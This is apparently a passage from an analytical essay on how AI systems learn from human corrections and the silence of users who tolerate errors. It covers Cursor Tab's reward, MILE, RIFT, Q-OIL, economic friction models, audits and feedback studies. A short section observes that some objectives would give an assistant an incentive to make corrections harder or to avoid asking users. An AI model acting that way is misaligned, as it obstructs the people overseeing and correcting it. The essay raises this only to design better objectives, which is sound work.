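Cursor trains its autocomplete model, Tab, to the opposite rule, counting silence as rejection. Tab predicts the programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which takes effect only if the programmer presses a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains Tab on more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, an unaccepted one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0.

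If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The average reward for a suggestion is 0.15 at p = 0.4 and -0.15 at p = 0.1. Unlike a reward that consists only of penalties, this one gives the model a reason to make useful suggestions. The real reward also depends on other factors, such as the length of the suggestion.

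The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the reduction came almost entirely from suggestions that users would have ignored.

Counting silence against the model makes sense for Tab because users must act to approve a suggestion. Ignoring a suggestion takes less effort than accepting it, so silence means that nothing seemed good enough to accept. But effort now distorts the record against the model. A programmer may reasonably skip a correct suggestion that would save two seconds but take three to read, and the model gets a penalty for it.

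Opt-in approval doesn't eliminate tolerated errors either. Suppose the office assistant offers a draft that would save the user 5 minutes but contains a flaw that will later waste 2. If fixing the flaw takes 3 minutes, the user is best off accepting the draft as it is. Under a reward like Tab's, the assistant would then score the same as for a perfect draft.

### Tasks for which good enough is the goal

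For many tasks, a machine only needs to learn which behavior is acceptable. *Learning from Interventions*, the 2020 paper by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues that introduced Expert Intervention Learning, considers tasks such as driving and handling objects, which a robot can do in several ways that the user finds equally good. Few people care which route a robot arm takes to put a peg in a hole, as long as the peg ends up there. Ranking the acceptable routes would take up the supervisor's time without benefiting anyone.

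This saves considerable human time. The robot car learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control, and the supervisor decided when to provide it. Correcting everything may also be a less efficient way to teach. When Spencer and colleagues varied their simulated expert's threshold, an intermediate setting worked best. A very strict expert had to supply more samples and kept the car out of situations it could have learned from, while a very tolerant one gave too little useful feedback. The researchers measured this after only 200 time steps, so the result reflects how quickly the car learned rather than how well it would eventually drive.

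More detailed feedback can also take more time than it saves. If the office user spent half a minute rating each of the day's 20 receipts, the ratings would take 10 minutes and be worthwhile only if they prevented at least five 2-minute errors. One day of ratings could save that much time the next day if the assistant misplaces every receipt, but the user is better off not rating an assistant that makes unrelated slips once a week.

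The case for "good enough" is strongest when small errors are rare, they affect only the person who tolerates them, and the effort of correcting them stays the same. If that effort changes, as it does when the button cuts a correction to 1 minute, what the software has learned goes out of date. Software that didn't account for the button would treat the extra corrections as a sign that its filing had become worse or the user had become stricter.

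## Training objectives that include the cost of stepping in

Software can account for the new button if its training objective includes the effort a correction takes. It would then predict more corrections as soon as the button appeared.

### A model of the decision to stay silent

Korkmaz and Bıyık build the noisy threshold rule into the training objective of their method, MILE. The person compares the value of the action they would take with the average value of what they expect the robot to do. If the difference is D, they step in with probability Φ((D − c) / s).

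MILE calculates D without a reward function by assuming that a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The difference in value between two actions is then the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the office user, filing by hand, would choose the right folder 95% of the time and a particular wrong one 5% of the time. The right folder is then worth ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.9 units more than the wrong one. If the user is certain that the assistant will choose that wrong folder, D is 2.9. With c at 3 and s at 1, a user who has the right folder in mind steps in 48% of the time. If the user thinks the assistant has only a 50% chance of choosing the wrong folder, D is 1.5 and the rate falls to 6%.

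D does not measure time in minutes. A user who would choose the right folder 99% of the time has a D of 4.6, even if a misplaced receipt wastes no more of their time than it would for a less consistent user. The method therefore treats consistency as a sign that the choice matters, which is reasonable for a careful expert but not for someone who files everything by habit.

MILE trains two neural networks together. The policy network predicts what the person would do, and the robot later uses it to act. The "mental model" network predicts what the person expects the robot to do. Training minimises

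λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂.

J₁ measures how badly the networks predict whether the person steps in at each moment, and it changes both networks. J₂ measures how badly the policy predicts the person's actions while they are in control, and it changes only the policy. Korkmaz and Bıyık weight the two equally by setting λ to 0.5. The robot doesn't need the mental model after training.

Silence affects training through J₁. If the networks give a probability p that the person will step in, a silent moment adds a penalty of −ln(1 − p). With c at 3 and s at 1, the penalty is 0.001 when D is 0, 0.17 when D is 2 and 1.8 when D is 4, so silence pushes the networks away from predicting a large error but does little to separate a small error from none. If a designer wrongly set c to 1, the penalty at D = 2 would rise to 1.8, and silence would count as strong evidence against an error of that size.

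A lot depends on c, but MILE does not learn it from people. Korkmaz and Bıyık tuned it in simulation to keep interventions below 30%. Across five tasks they used values of c from 3 to 150 and s from 1 to 200, because the logarithms differ in scale from task to task. These settings help training run smoothly, but they don't measure anyone's effort. Taken literally, the settings for four of the tasks imply that people step in 21% to 33% of the time even when they expect the robot to do exactly as well as they would.

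### Results with MILE

In simulation, after one round of training on at most 15 recordings, MILE had the best results in two of four tasks and tied for first in the others. The other methods included HG-DAgger, RLIF and two that copy both the person's actions and the robot's uncorrected ones, with different weights. In a 20-round test, MILE took at most 10 rounds to match the success rate of the program that supplied the corrections, and then exceeded it.

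These tests favoured MILE in two ways. The simulated person stepped in according to the same threshold rule that MILE assumes, and the competing methods were not given the expert demonstrations they normally start with. When the researchers supplied demonstrations in a drawer-opening task, the methods based on copying became competitive, although their success rates levelled off near the expert's. With five demonstrations, RLIF still did worse than MILE.

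A test on a real robot arm avoids the first problem because a person decided when to take over. The arm had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole with very little clearance. After four rounds of three recordings each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the other methods had barely improved.

Korkmaz and Bıyık also tested how well the model predicts when people step in. Ten people supervised the same arm without being told how often to intervene, and they intervened about 30% to 40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than a rule that always predicts no intervention, which would be right 60% to 70% of the time. It also beat an ordinary neural network trained on interventions from earlier rounds. This is decent evidence that a threshold model captures something about people's choices. It doesn't show that c reflects effort, because the researchers didn't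 measure or vary the effort of taking over.

The model is also based only on the current situation, although Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. This is a serious limitation, given the finding that supervisors respond to stalled progress.

### What correction rates can reveal

Software can't learn c from a correction rate alone, because under the noisy rule the rate determines only (D − c) / s. A rate of 16% means that the error loss is one standard deviation below the threshold, and many combinations of D, c and s fit that.

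| User | Error loss (D) | Cost of stepping in (c) | Noise (s) | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerates small errors | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 16% |
| Busy, with larger losses | 12 minutes | 13 minutes | 1 minute | 16% |
| Busy, with erratic judgement | 9 minutes | 13 minutes | 4 minutes | 16% |

The busy users would gain far more from better filing, but their corrections look the same as the other users'. More data of the same kind would only make the 16% estimate more precise.

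Comparing several kinds of error helps a little. If the user corrects 16% of misplaced receipts and 84% of wrongly dated invoices, the loss from an invoice error is two standard deviations larger than the loss from a receipt error, but the absolute size of each is still unknown. Work known to be right can set the scale, because its D is 0. If the user "corrects" 0.13% of such work, c is three times s, and the loss from a misplaced receipt must be two-thirds of c. But that rate is only about one correction in 740 correct items, so a few accidental clicks could ruin the estimate.

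Changing the effort of correcting separates the quantities much better. The user corrects 16% of misplaced receipts when a correction takes 3 minutes and 84% when the button cuts it to 1. The two rates give two equations:

(D − 3) / s = −1

(D − 1) / s = 1

Subtracting the first from the second gives 2 / s = 2, so s is 1 minute and D is 2. With 100 receipts at each cost and independent decisions, the standard error of the estimated loss would be about 0.1 minutes.

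The method works only if nothing else changes along with the effort of correcting. If the vendor releases the button and a new version of the assistant on the same day, the extra corrections may come from new errors. Comparing busy afternoons with quiet ones has a similar weakness, since the work may differ. Offering the button on randomly chosen days would avoid both problems, and it would never make correcting harder than it is now.

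Software that counts only the time spent on corrections can underestimate the loss from an error. Suppose the 3 minutes and the 1 minute are accurate timings, but the user also finds every correction awkward and would give up 2 minutes to avoid the awkwardness. The corrections are then as burdensome as losing 5 and 3 minutes instead of 3 and 1, and the same correction rates imply an error loss of 4 minutes instead of the 2 that the software would estimate.

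Inattention causes a different mistake. If the user looks at only half of the receipts, the correction rates fall to 8% and 42%. Applying the same two equations to these rates gives an error loss of about 0.7 minutes, although the true loss is still 2 minutes. The problem would show up in the outdated agendas, because the user would correct only half of them at either cost.

### Friction models

Often nobody knows how much effort a correction takes, or can change it. Economists face the same problem when people don't respond to a change in prices or returns. Rosett (1959), in *A Statistical Model of Friction in Economics*, extended maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable, to cases where the outcome doesn't respond at all over part of the range. Richards, Gómez and Printezis (2014), in *Hysteresis, Price Acceptance, and Reference Prices*,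 describe his example of an investor who changes their holdings of an asset only after a large change in its yield, because of transaction costs that the researcher can't observe.

In the usual form of the model, a person would like to make a change of

y* = βx + u,

where x is something the researcher can measure, β is how strongly the person responds to it, and u is normal noise with standard deviation s. If y* is above an upper threshold U, the person makes a change of y* − U. If it is below a lower threshold L, they make a change of y* − L. Between the two, they do nothing, and the probability of that is

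Φ((U − βx) / s) − Φ((L − βx) / s).

The calculation has a separate term for inaction. The method neither discards inaction nor treats it as a sign that the person wanted no change.

Suppose the office assistant books meetings that turn out too short, and x is how far each one overran. The user adds nothing to the next such meeting if the last one overran by 10 minutes, adds 10 minutes after an overrun of 20, and 20 after an overrun of 30. With β at 1 and little noise, U is 10 minutes. The lower threshold might be different, since the user may be less bothered by a meeting that is too long than by one that is too short.

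In this version the person corrects only the part of the error above the threshold, which makes sense if each extra minute of change takes more effort. The office user's 3 minutes don't depend on the size of the change, so this user would either leave the meeting alone or fix it completely. The threshold would then appear as a gap in the record, with corrections of 15 or 20 minutes but none of 5. A designer who fitted the partial-correction version to this user would wrongly infer a 30-minute error from a 20-minute correction.

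An estimated threshold may also reflect more than effort. Richards and colleagues found that grocery shoppers ignored a wider range of prices when prices were more volatile. They attribute this to the value of waiting, since the price may soon move further. Supervisors can have a similar reason to wait, as experienced operators did when a stuck robot might free itself. A designer who attributed the whole threshold to effort would then overestimate how much a better button could change it.

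### Bounds on what people want

Chetty (2009), in *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions*, asks how strongly people would respond to a price if adjusting were effortless. He measures this response by the elasticity ε, roughly the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. People may respond less than this because of frictions such as adjustment costs, inattention or habit. Friction models give a single value for ε, but only after assuming a particular form for the friction. Chetty instead calculates the range of values that would fit the data, assuming only that people's average loss from not choosing the best amount is at most a share δ of what they spend on the good.

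Suppose a price rises by 20%, purchases don't change, and δ is 1%. Buying an amount that differs from the best one by a small fraction g loses about g² / (2ε) of spending, so people may be off by as much as √(2εδ) in either direction. They could have bought too little before the rise and too much after it, without changing what they bought. The best amount falls by 0.2ε, so a complete lack of response is possible whenever

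0.2ε ≤ 2√(2εδ), which means ε ≤ 8δ / 0.2² = 2.

The true elasticity could be anything from 0 to 2. If purchases also stayed the same after a 40% price rise, the maximum would be 0.5. One large change is therefore much more informative than several small ones, and the same should be true of changes in the effort needed to correct a machine.

Chetty applied the method to working hours, which many studies had found to respond very little to taxes. Ignoring the tax changes in those studies would typically have cost people less than 1% of their earnings, so those who kept the same hours were not necessarily indifferent to the tax. After allowing for frictions, he estimated an elasticity of 0.33 for the hours of people in work.

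The same approach applies to the office. Suppose the designer knows only that a correction takes the user between 2 and 4 minutes and that the noise has a standard deviation between 0.5 and 2 minutes. A correction rate of 16% means the loss from a misplaced receipt is one standard deviation below the time a correction takes. The loss is then between 2 − 2 = 0 and 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 minutes, a range too wide to be very useful.

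Suppose the button cuts the effort of a correction to between 0.5 and 1.5 minutes, and the correction rate rises to 84%. The loss from each misplaced receipt must then be halfway between the old figure and the new one, which puts it between 1.25 and 2.75 minutes. With 20 misplaced receipts a day, the user loses at least 25 minutes a day. A standing instruction that takes 12 minutes to write is therefore worthwhile on the first day, and the designer doesn't need a more exact figure.

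The bounds are only as reliable as the limits used to calculate them. Chetty says that δ has to come from outside the data and considers 1% a plausible benchmark. The designer's range for c is also a judgement, but the calculation shows how much the answer depends on that range.

### Emergency stops as incomplete instructions

A machine still has to act when several objectives fit the record. Choosing how to act is hardest when the supervisor has only an emergency stop, which halts the robot without showing it what to do instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* treats avoiding stops as a constraint that leaves a set of permitted policies. Only the best policy would remain if the supervisor stopped every action that differed from the best one, while almost every policy would remain if the supervisor stopped just one bad action in one situation. The paper proves that whenever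 more than one pattern of behaviour remains, any fixed way of choosing among them is wrong for some possible reward.

RIFT chooses among the remaining policies with the help of the one the robot had before the stops. At each step, the robot's reward is

−(chance of a stop) − ω × (distance from the old policy).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and ω is a small weight. The robot therefore changes the behavior that leads to stops and otherwise stays close to what it did before.

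Suppose the office assistant chooses the right folder for 60% of receipts, one that causes a 2-minute error for 30%, and one that causes a 10-minute error for 10%. The user has only a stop button and follows the sharp rule, so only the 10-minute error leads to a stop. With a very small ω, RIFT removes that error and keeps the other two choices at their old ratio of two to one. The average loss falls from 1.6 minutes to 0.67. RLIF penalises interventions without staying close to the old policy, so its objective rates the two remaining folders equally. If it chose them equally often, the average loss would be 1 minute.

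The result depends on the old policy. If the assistant had originally chosen the right folder 30% of the time and the 2-minute error 60%, RIFT would leave an average loss of 1.33 minutes, which is worse than choosing at random between the two. RIFT avoids adding new tolerated errors if the old policy was good, but it does not correct existing ones. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately gave RIFT an old policy that was trained only to avoid stops and succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly improved it.

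With more useful starting policies, RIFT landed successfully in 99% of trials on the simulated lunar landing task, compared with 62% for RLIF. When the stop came 32 steps late, RIFT still succeeded in 99% of trials and RLIF in only 1%. RIFT succeeded in 95% of trials even when the supervisor failed to press the button at 99% of the steps where they should have.

That last result offers limited reassurance about errors that supervisors tolerate. A supervisor who misses stops at random lowers the average penalty for every kind of error, but the robot still learns which actions are bad. A threshold removes the penalty for small errors completely. RIFT's advantage over RLIF was largest in the tests with higher thresholds, but that advantage came from the old policy. All the supervisors were programs, so it is unclear how the method would work with people.

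### Corrections as suggestions to explore

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed Q-OIL to treat a correction as a suggestion worth trying, because people's corrections are often no better than the robot's own actions. Q-OIL adds a bonus for corrective actions to the ordinary task reward.

The robot favours actions with a high "optimistic" score, which is the sum of the immediate task reward, the bonus if a person took the action, and the value of what follows. The separate value function calculates that last part without the bonus, so an action that leads to a takeover gets no credit for the bonuses that follow. Suppose each step of a correction earned a bonus of 0.1, a correction lasted 20 steps and each step counted for 99% as much as the one before. With a single value function, the action that led to the takeover would get credit for 1.8 in future bonuses, more than the reward of 1 for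 finishing the task.

As corrections become rarer, they make up less of the training data, so the bonus has less influence and the task reward determines what the machine learns. The method also copies the person's corrections to a small extent, which speeds up early learning.

Q-OIL had the highest success rates when four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks. One person then supervised a real robot arm on three tasks. Q-OIL's success rate was 10% to 50% higher than the other methods', and the person did almost 30% less work with it. In two harder tasks with a pair of arms, the researchers compared Q-OIL with a similar method that had no bonus.

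| Task | Method | Complete successes | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Q-OIL | 50% of 30 trials | 18.1% |
| | Without the bonus | 0% of 30 trials | 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Q-OIL | 70% of 10 trials | 10.7% |
| | Without the bonus | 30% of 10 trials | 23.8% |

The difference on the bottle task is large, but each method seems to have been trained only once on each task, so luck in training could explain part of it. The 10 coffee trials are too few to conclude much from.

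Q-OIL avoids the main fault of a penalty for corrections, because it does not reward a machine for making people put up with errors. But it relies entirely on the task reward to penalize errors that people leave uncorrected. If the office assistant earned 1 for every completed expense claim, whichever folder the receipt ended up in, Q-OIL would give it no reason to file receipts properly unless the user corrected its filing. The researchers found that Q-OIL reduced how much people had to intervene, even though its objective does not include the person's effort.

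### What to minimise

An objective that includes the person's effort should count the minutes they lose, whether or not they step in. Under the sharp rule, a person who leaves an error alone loses D, and a person who corrects it loses c. They choose the smaller, so the average burden is

E[min(D, c)].

The next table compares this with counting corrections, for a day with one outdated agenda and 20 misplaced receipts. The last column includes the time the user wastes by misjudging errors. The figures exclude correct work that the user undoes by mistake.

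| | Errors corrected | Burden, sharp rule | Burden, 1-minute noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting takes 3 minutes, as before | 4.2 | 43 minutes | 46.2 minutes |
| Correcting takes 4 minutes | 1.5 | 44 minutes | 44.9 minutes |
| Correcting takes 1 minute | 17.8 | 21 minutes | 24.2 minutes |
| A misplaced receipt loses 1 minute instead of 2 | 1.5 | 23 minutes | 23.9 minutes |

The correction counts assume the usual noise. Training an assistant to minimise corrections would reward a harder correction procedure as much as better filing, and would reward the quick button least. Under the sharp rule, either the button or better filing cuts the burden by about half, and making correction harder never reduces it.

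With noise in the user's judgment, raising the effort of a correction from 3 minutes to 4 saves the user 1.3 minutes a day, because they make fewer corrections that aren't worth the time. An objective based on the minutes people actually spend would give the assistant a slight incentive to obstruct them. The designer can remove that incentive by using min(D, c) with estimates of both quantities. A clearer display is a better way to prevent wasted corrections. Cutting the noise to half a minute would reduce the burden to 43.5 minutes without making corrections harder.

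Counting the burden also rewards the assistant for removing small errors, because below the threshold, each minute taken off an error reduces the burden by a minute. If each minute of burden counted as 1 against the assistant, a gain of 0.05 in speed from each extra minute of error would no longer make the error worthwhile.

The assistant would also benefit from grouping errors. If it noticed the filing fault and asked one question that took 12 minutes to settle, the month's burden would be 12 minutes instead of 800. A penalty for each correction might instead teach the assistant to avoid asking.

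Above the threshold, however, the formula gives no reason to improve. Reducing the loss from an outdated agenda from 10 minutes to 9 changes nothing if the user always corrects it in 3. That is a mistake if some errors go unseen. When the user misses a share m of them, the burden is

(1 − m) × min(D, c) + m × D.

If the user misses one outdated agenda in ten, they lose an average of 3.7 minutes per agenda error instead of 3. If they look at only 17% of the assistant's work, the average rises to 8.8 minutes. The total should also include the time spent looking, since an assistant that needs constant watching is a burden even when it makes no mistakes.

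The objective needs a separate term for losses to other people, because D leaves them out. This term should count in full the 10 minutes that colleagues lose to a long-winded message. Capping it at c would be wrong, because the cap applies only if somebody will step in once the loss is large enough.

The hardest part is estimating D for errors that the user leaves alone. If the designer overlooks something that discourages correction, such as awkwardness, the estimates of both the burden and the loss will be too low. Summaries that made errors seem smaller would also lower the estimated loss. Such an objective therefore needs some measurements of D that don't depend on users' corrections, such as audits of uncorrected work.

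## Ways to find out what silence hides

An audit can measure errors that the user never corrected, because a reviewer checks the work whether or not correcting it seemed worth the effort to the user. Suppose the office user has left 1,000 pieces of the assistant's work uncorrected. A reviewer checks 50 of them, picked at random, and finds small errors in 15, an estimated error rate of 30%. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 43%, or 170 to 430 of the 1,000 pieces with small errors.

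Checking 200 cases instead of 50 would narrow the interval to about 24% to 36%. Whether the extra checks are worth the reviewer's time depends on the decision they inform. If all the errors come from one filing fault that a 12-minute instruction would fix, even ten checks could be enough. Three errors in ten checks would give an interval of about 7% to 65%, and even the low end would mean some 70 errors and 140 lost minutes, far more than the 12 minutes the instruction takes.

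A small random sample often misses rare errors. If ten of the 1,000 cases contain a 10-minute error, a sample of 50 will miss all ten about 60% of the time.

### Why the sample has to be random

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents take part in political discussions on behalf of their users. Users can edit anything their agent writes, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents had ever revised an opinion. The site therefore sends each user a weekly email showing the agent's action that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

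Emailing people about hand-picked risky cases is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it can't show how common they are. About half of the 15 complaints that Low and colleagues analysed came after such an email, and the researchers warn against treating the resulting rates as typical. The complaints are still useful as examples of what people may otherwise leave alone. One user softened a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and another wanted simpler language.

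A reviewer can concentrate on risky cases and still get a fair estimate of the overall error rate, as long as they choose cases at random within each group. Suppose the assistant marks 100 of the 1,000 cases as doubtful. The reviewer checks 25 of these and finds 20 errors, then checks 25 of the other 900 and finds 6. Pooling the checks would give an error rate of 26 / 50 = 52%. Applying each group's error rate to the whole group gives 80 errors among the doubtful cases and 216 among the rest, or about 30% overall.

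### What reviewers miss

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that reviewers also missed small but important errors in a long list of an agent's steps. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with 21 people in which the researchers planted two kinds of error in an AI assistant's advice. Six people noticed a recommendation that broke one of their stated requirements, and only one noticed a statement that contradicted the source it cited.

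Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as an error. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. In 5 of the 40 trials, the participant failed to identify an error. Two of these involved a hotel that was slightly more expensive than necessary but had better transport links. A reviewer marking work only as right or wrong would have to force such a case into one category, so it is better to ask how many minutes or dollars the user has lost.

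A second reviewer can help estimate how many errors the first one missed. Suppose the second reviewer checks the same 50 cases independently and finds 12 errors, 10 of which are among the first reviewer's 15. The first reviewer caught 10 of the second one's 12, or 83%, which suggests about 15 / 0.83 = 18 errors in total. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see. For example, neither reviewer would notice that a message wasted ten colleagues' time if they only checked its facts.

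Users who are silent in the log may also have corrected an error elsewhere. In two of Zhou and colleagues' trials, participants found minor errors in a document, downloaded the file and fixed it themselves, since the errors were unlikely to affect the agent's later planning. The agent had no record of these corrections. Comparing the assistant's version of a file with the one the user finally keeps would reveal some of them.

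### Making corrections easier

If correcting takes less effort, people should correct smaller errors. A one-click signal that something is wrong takes the least effort, but it leaves the receipt in the wrong folder. Suppose a click takes 6 seconds, and the user thinks that one click in 20 will lead to a fix that prevents four more filing errors. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 times the loss from one error, so clicking is worthwhile if each error wastes more than 30 seconds.

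With the usual 1-minute noise, the user would click on 93% of misplaced receipts and 31% of correctly filed ones, though the second figure is probably too high. A click is therefore much weaker evidence of an error than a 3-minute correction. A click is about three times as likely after an error as after correct work, while a 3-minute correction is over 100 times as likely. But not clicking is informative, because it is only a tenth as likely after a misplaced receipt as after a correct one, whereas not making a 3-minute correction is almost equally likely after either.

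No study seems to have measured how a one-click signal or an undo button, on its own, changes how often people correct an AI agent. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring this in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. They built Pista, a spreadsheet agent that pauses after each meaningful step, shows the formula it used and lets the user correct that step alone. If the correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them in a separate branch and keeps the original. Sixteen people did one task with Pista and another with a version of the agent that lacked these features.

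| Average per session | Pista | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issues detected | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per instruction | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Share of subtasks completed | 53% | 50% |

Instructions were less than half as long with Pista, so correcting a step took less effort. Participants also gave fewer instructions, averaging 3.18 according to one passage of the paper and 2.19 according to another, compared with 4.00 for the plain agent. It is unclear whether they corrected more errors, because the difference in issues detected is small and Pista, not the participant, pointed out some of the issues. Pista also explains each step, which may have helped people notice errors they would have wanted to correct anyway.

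Part of the benefit may come from reducing risk. Many participants were reluctant to give the plain agent another instruction because it might redo everything and break the spreadsheet. With Pista, 15 of the 16 participants used the branches. For the office user whose corrections fail one time in four, an undo button that prevented any further damage would lower the threshold from 5.3 minutes to 4.

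People may look less closely at a system that seems easy to correct. One participant trusted Pista more and felt less need to check its work thoroughly. If this reaction is common, a designer could lower the threshold for correction and still see fewer corrections.

Guided corrections can also save effort. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends offering specific alternatives instead of leaving people to describe what they want. For a misplaced receipt, the assistant could list the three most likely folders. The same guidance warns against relying on corrections to make up for poor results.

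### Reviewing a plan or a group of steps

Reviewing a whole plan lets a user prevent several errors with one correction. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a tool that shows the user a plan before the agent starts work, lets the user rewrite parts of it, and saves the user's reasons for the changes for later tasks. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, though not necessarily because plans are easier to correct.

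A plan can't reveal errors that the agent makes while carrying it out. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated when to pause a task for a check. Their model adds up the time needed to confirm the work so far, find the first error, correct it and redo the later steps. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, there is a 59% chance that the first five are all right and a 35% chance that the first ten are. An error at step 2 means redoing four steps if the user finds it at step 5, and nine if the user finds it at step 10. Checking after every step would avoid most of this repetition but interrupt the user ten times.

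In an experiment with 48 people, the scheduled checks cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The agents were simulated, with errors chosen in advance, and the model assumes that every error has to be fixed. The result shows that well-timed checks save time, but it doesn't show whether they lead people to correct errors they would otherwise tolerate.

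### Reactions without a correction

People often react to an error even when they do nothing about it. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, six hours a day, with no researcher present. They had the robot make some errors on purpose, such as leaving out the capsule or failing to pick up the full cup, and then correct them. It also made some unplanned errors. Over 39 visits by 49 people, the robot made 43 errors, and people visibly or audibly reacted to 42 of them.

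People's reactions revealed more of the robot's errors than their physical help did. They helped after 44% of the errors, so a log of that help would have left out more than half. Their comments could also explain what had gone wrong. One person who saw the robot drop a capsule said it wouldn't be able to brew without one. People in groups volunteered details about 22 of 23 errors, but people alone did so for only 3 of 20. The office user mostly works alone, so they would probably say very little.

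The 97.67% is the share of errors that drew a reaction. Detecting errors from reactions depends on how likely a reaction is to mean an error, which is much less certain. People smiled during 60% of errors, but in 62% of visits they also smiled when nothing was going wrong. For leaning in, the figures were 47% and 41%. Grimacing was a better sign of an error, at 21% and 0%.

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first in each pair is a share of errors and the second is a share of visits, but they give a rough idea of how strongly each reaction indicates an error. If the chance of an error was 30% beforehand, seeing someone lean in would raise it only to about 33%. Seeing a grimace would raise it to about 56%, even if people actually grimace during 7% of visits without an error, a rate that 39 visits can't rule out.

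Some participants mistook correct behaviour for an error, for example when the robot gripped a cup tightly or took two cups so that a hot drink would be easier to hold. Others reacted because an earlier error had not happened again. Reactions can also be hard to match to specific actions. The average delay was 19 seconds, with wide variation, and an AI agent could take many more actions in that time.

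The high reaction rate may not apply to small errors in routine work. The robot was a novelty, and its visitors were waiting for a drink that an error might spoil. Even so, people often lost interest. Three of the seven who came back walked away, looked at their phones or read the consent forms while the robot worked.

Privacy is a further obstacle. Stiber and colleagues taped off the recording area, put up signs, kept recordings only of people who had given written consent, and excluded the speech of passers-by. An office assistant that watched its user's face would need a camera running for much of the day and would also record colleagues who had never agreed to it, which is hard to justify for finding errors as minor as misplaced receipts.

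### Asking the user

The assistant could ask whether taxi receipts belong under "travel". After one silence, the expected loss on each later receipt was still about 0.6 minutes. If answering takes half a minute and resolves the uncertainty, the question saves more time than it takes by the next receipt. Asking again about every receipt would save almost nothing.

If asked whether the filing is fine, someone who tolerates an error may honestly say yes. "Which folder would you have chosen?" is a better question because the answer shows what the user prefers instead of what they will accept.

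*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measures how much effort such questions take from users. It counts each question as one unit of attention, and adds up to one more if the question is hard to read and up to one more if it isn't worth asking. Asking a customer to confirm their only order is avoidable, but asking them to approve a replacement is not, because only they can approve it. Another language model rates the questions. People compared conversations with the same number of questions, and when they judged that one took more effort, their choice matched the measure 75% of the time.

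Across eight language models and four customer-service settings, limiting an agent to between one and three questions per task reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73%. The agents kept 86% to 94% of the task reward they earned with no limit. Checking each proposed question against what the user had already said reduced the demand by a further 13%, with little loss of reward. The simulated users in these tests gave their preferences whenever an agent asked. Real users may ignore a question for the same reason they ignore a small error.

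Asking users questions can also make their later silence less reliable. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, 180 people used an AI assistant to make everyday choices, such as buying a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each participant received one good answer and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, an answer might meet someone's request for professional installation but miss their one-week deadline.

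People who had answered questions spent less time reviewing the advice and more often accepted it unchanged, including when it was wrong. They also felt the assistant understood them better. They were more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision they had been asked about. Because their answers also shaped the advice, the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting more personal advice. Either way, after an assistant asks about a folder, it has less reason than before to take a lack of complaints as a sign that nothing is wrong.

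Asking users a few questions about randomly chosen past work would avoid part of this problem, because they would be judging work they had already left uncorrected. Users could also be asked whether they had noticed the error at the time. Their answers would depend on memory, but almost no other method can distinguish errors they missed from errors they chose to leave.

### Missing feedback on eBay

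Researchers can sometimes estimate hidden dissatisfaction without asking anyone. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006, published in 2008) examined 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins from 2002. Buyers and sellers could rate each other, and about 99% of the ratings were positive, but 32% of buyers and 23% of sellers left no rating.

The method relies on two people being able to rate the same sale. The invented figures below show how it works in a simple case where everyone is either satisfied or dissatisfied, and either says so truthfully or stays silent.

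| | Seller praises | Seller complains | Seller is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer praises | 448 | 16 | 176 | 640 |
| Buyer complains | 16 | 4 | 20 | 40 |

Sellers are silent in half of the sales where the buyer complains, but in only 28% of those where the buyer is pleased. This suggests that dissatisfied sellers are more likely to keep quiet. Suppose satisfied sellers leave a rating with probability g and dissatisfied ones with probability b. The 448 sellers who praised the buyer then stand for 448 / g satisfied sellers, and similarly for the other cells, so

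448 / g + 16 / b = 640

16 / g + 4 / b = 40

The solution is g = 0.8 and b = 0.2. Of the sellers who left a rating, 464 were satisfied and 20 were not, so 96% of them were satisfied. Dividing 464 by g and 20 by b gives 580 satisfied and 100 dissatisfied sellers, which lowers the satisfaction rate to 85%.

Dellarocas and Wood distinguish three levels of satisfaction. Their fullest model also uses the timing of each rating and allows for people responding to the rating they receive. The table gives its estimates for buyers.

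| Buyer's experience | Share of buyers | Chance of rating the seller, if the seller hasn't yet rated them |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 67.7% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 2.6% |
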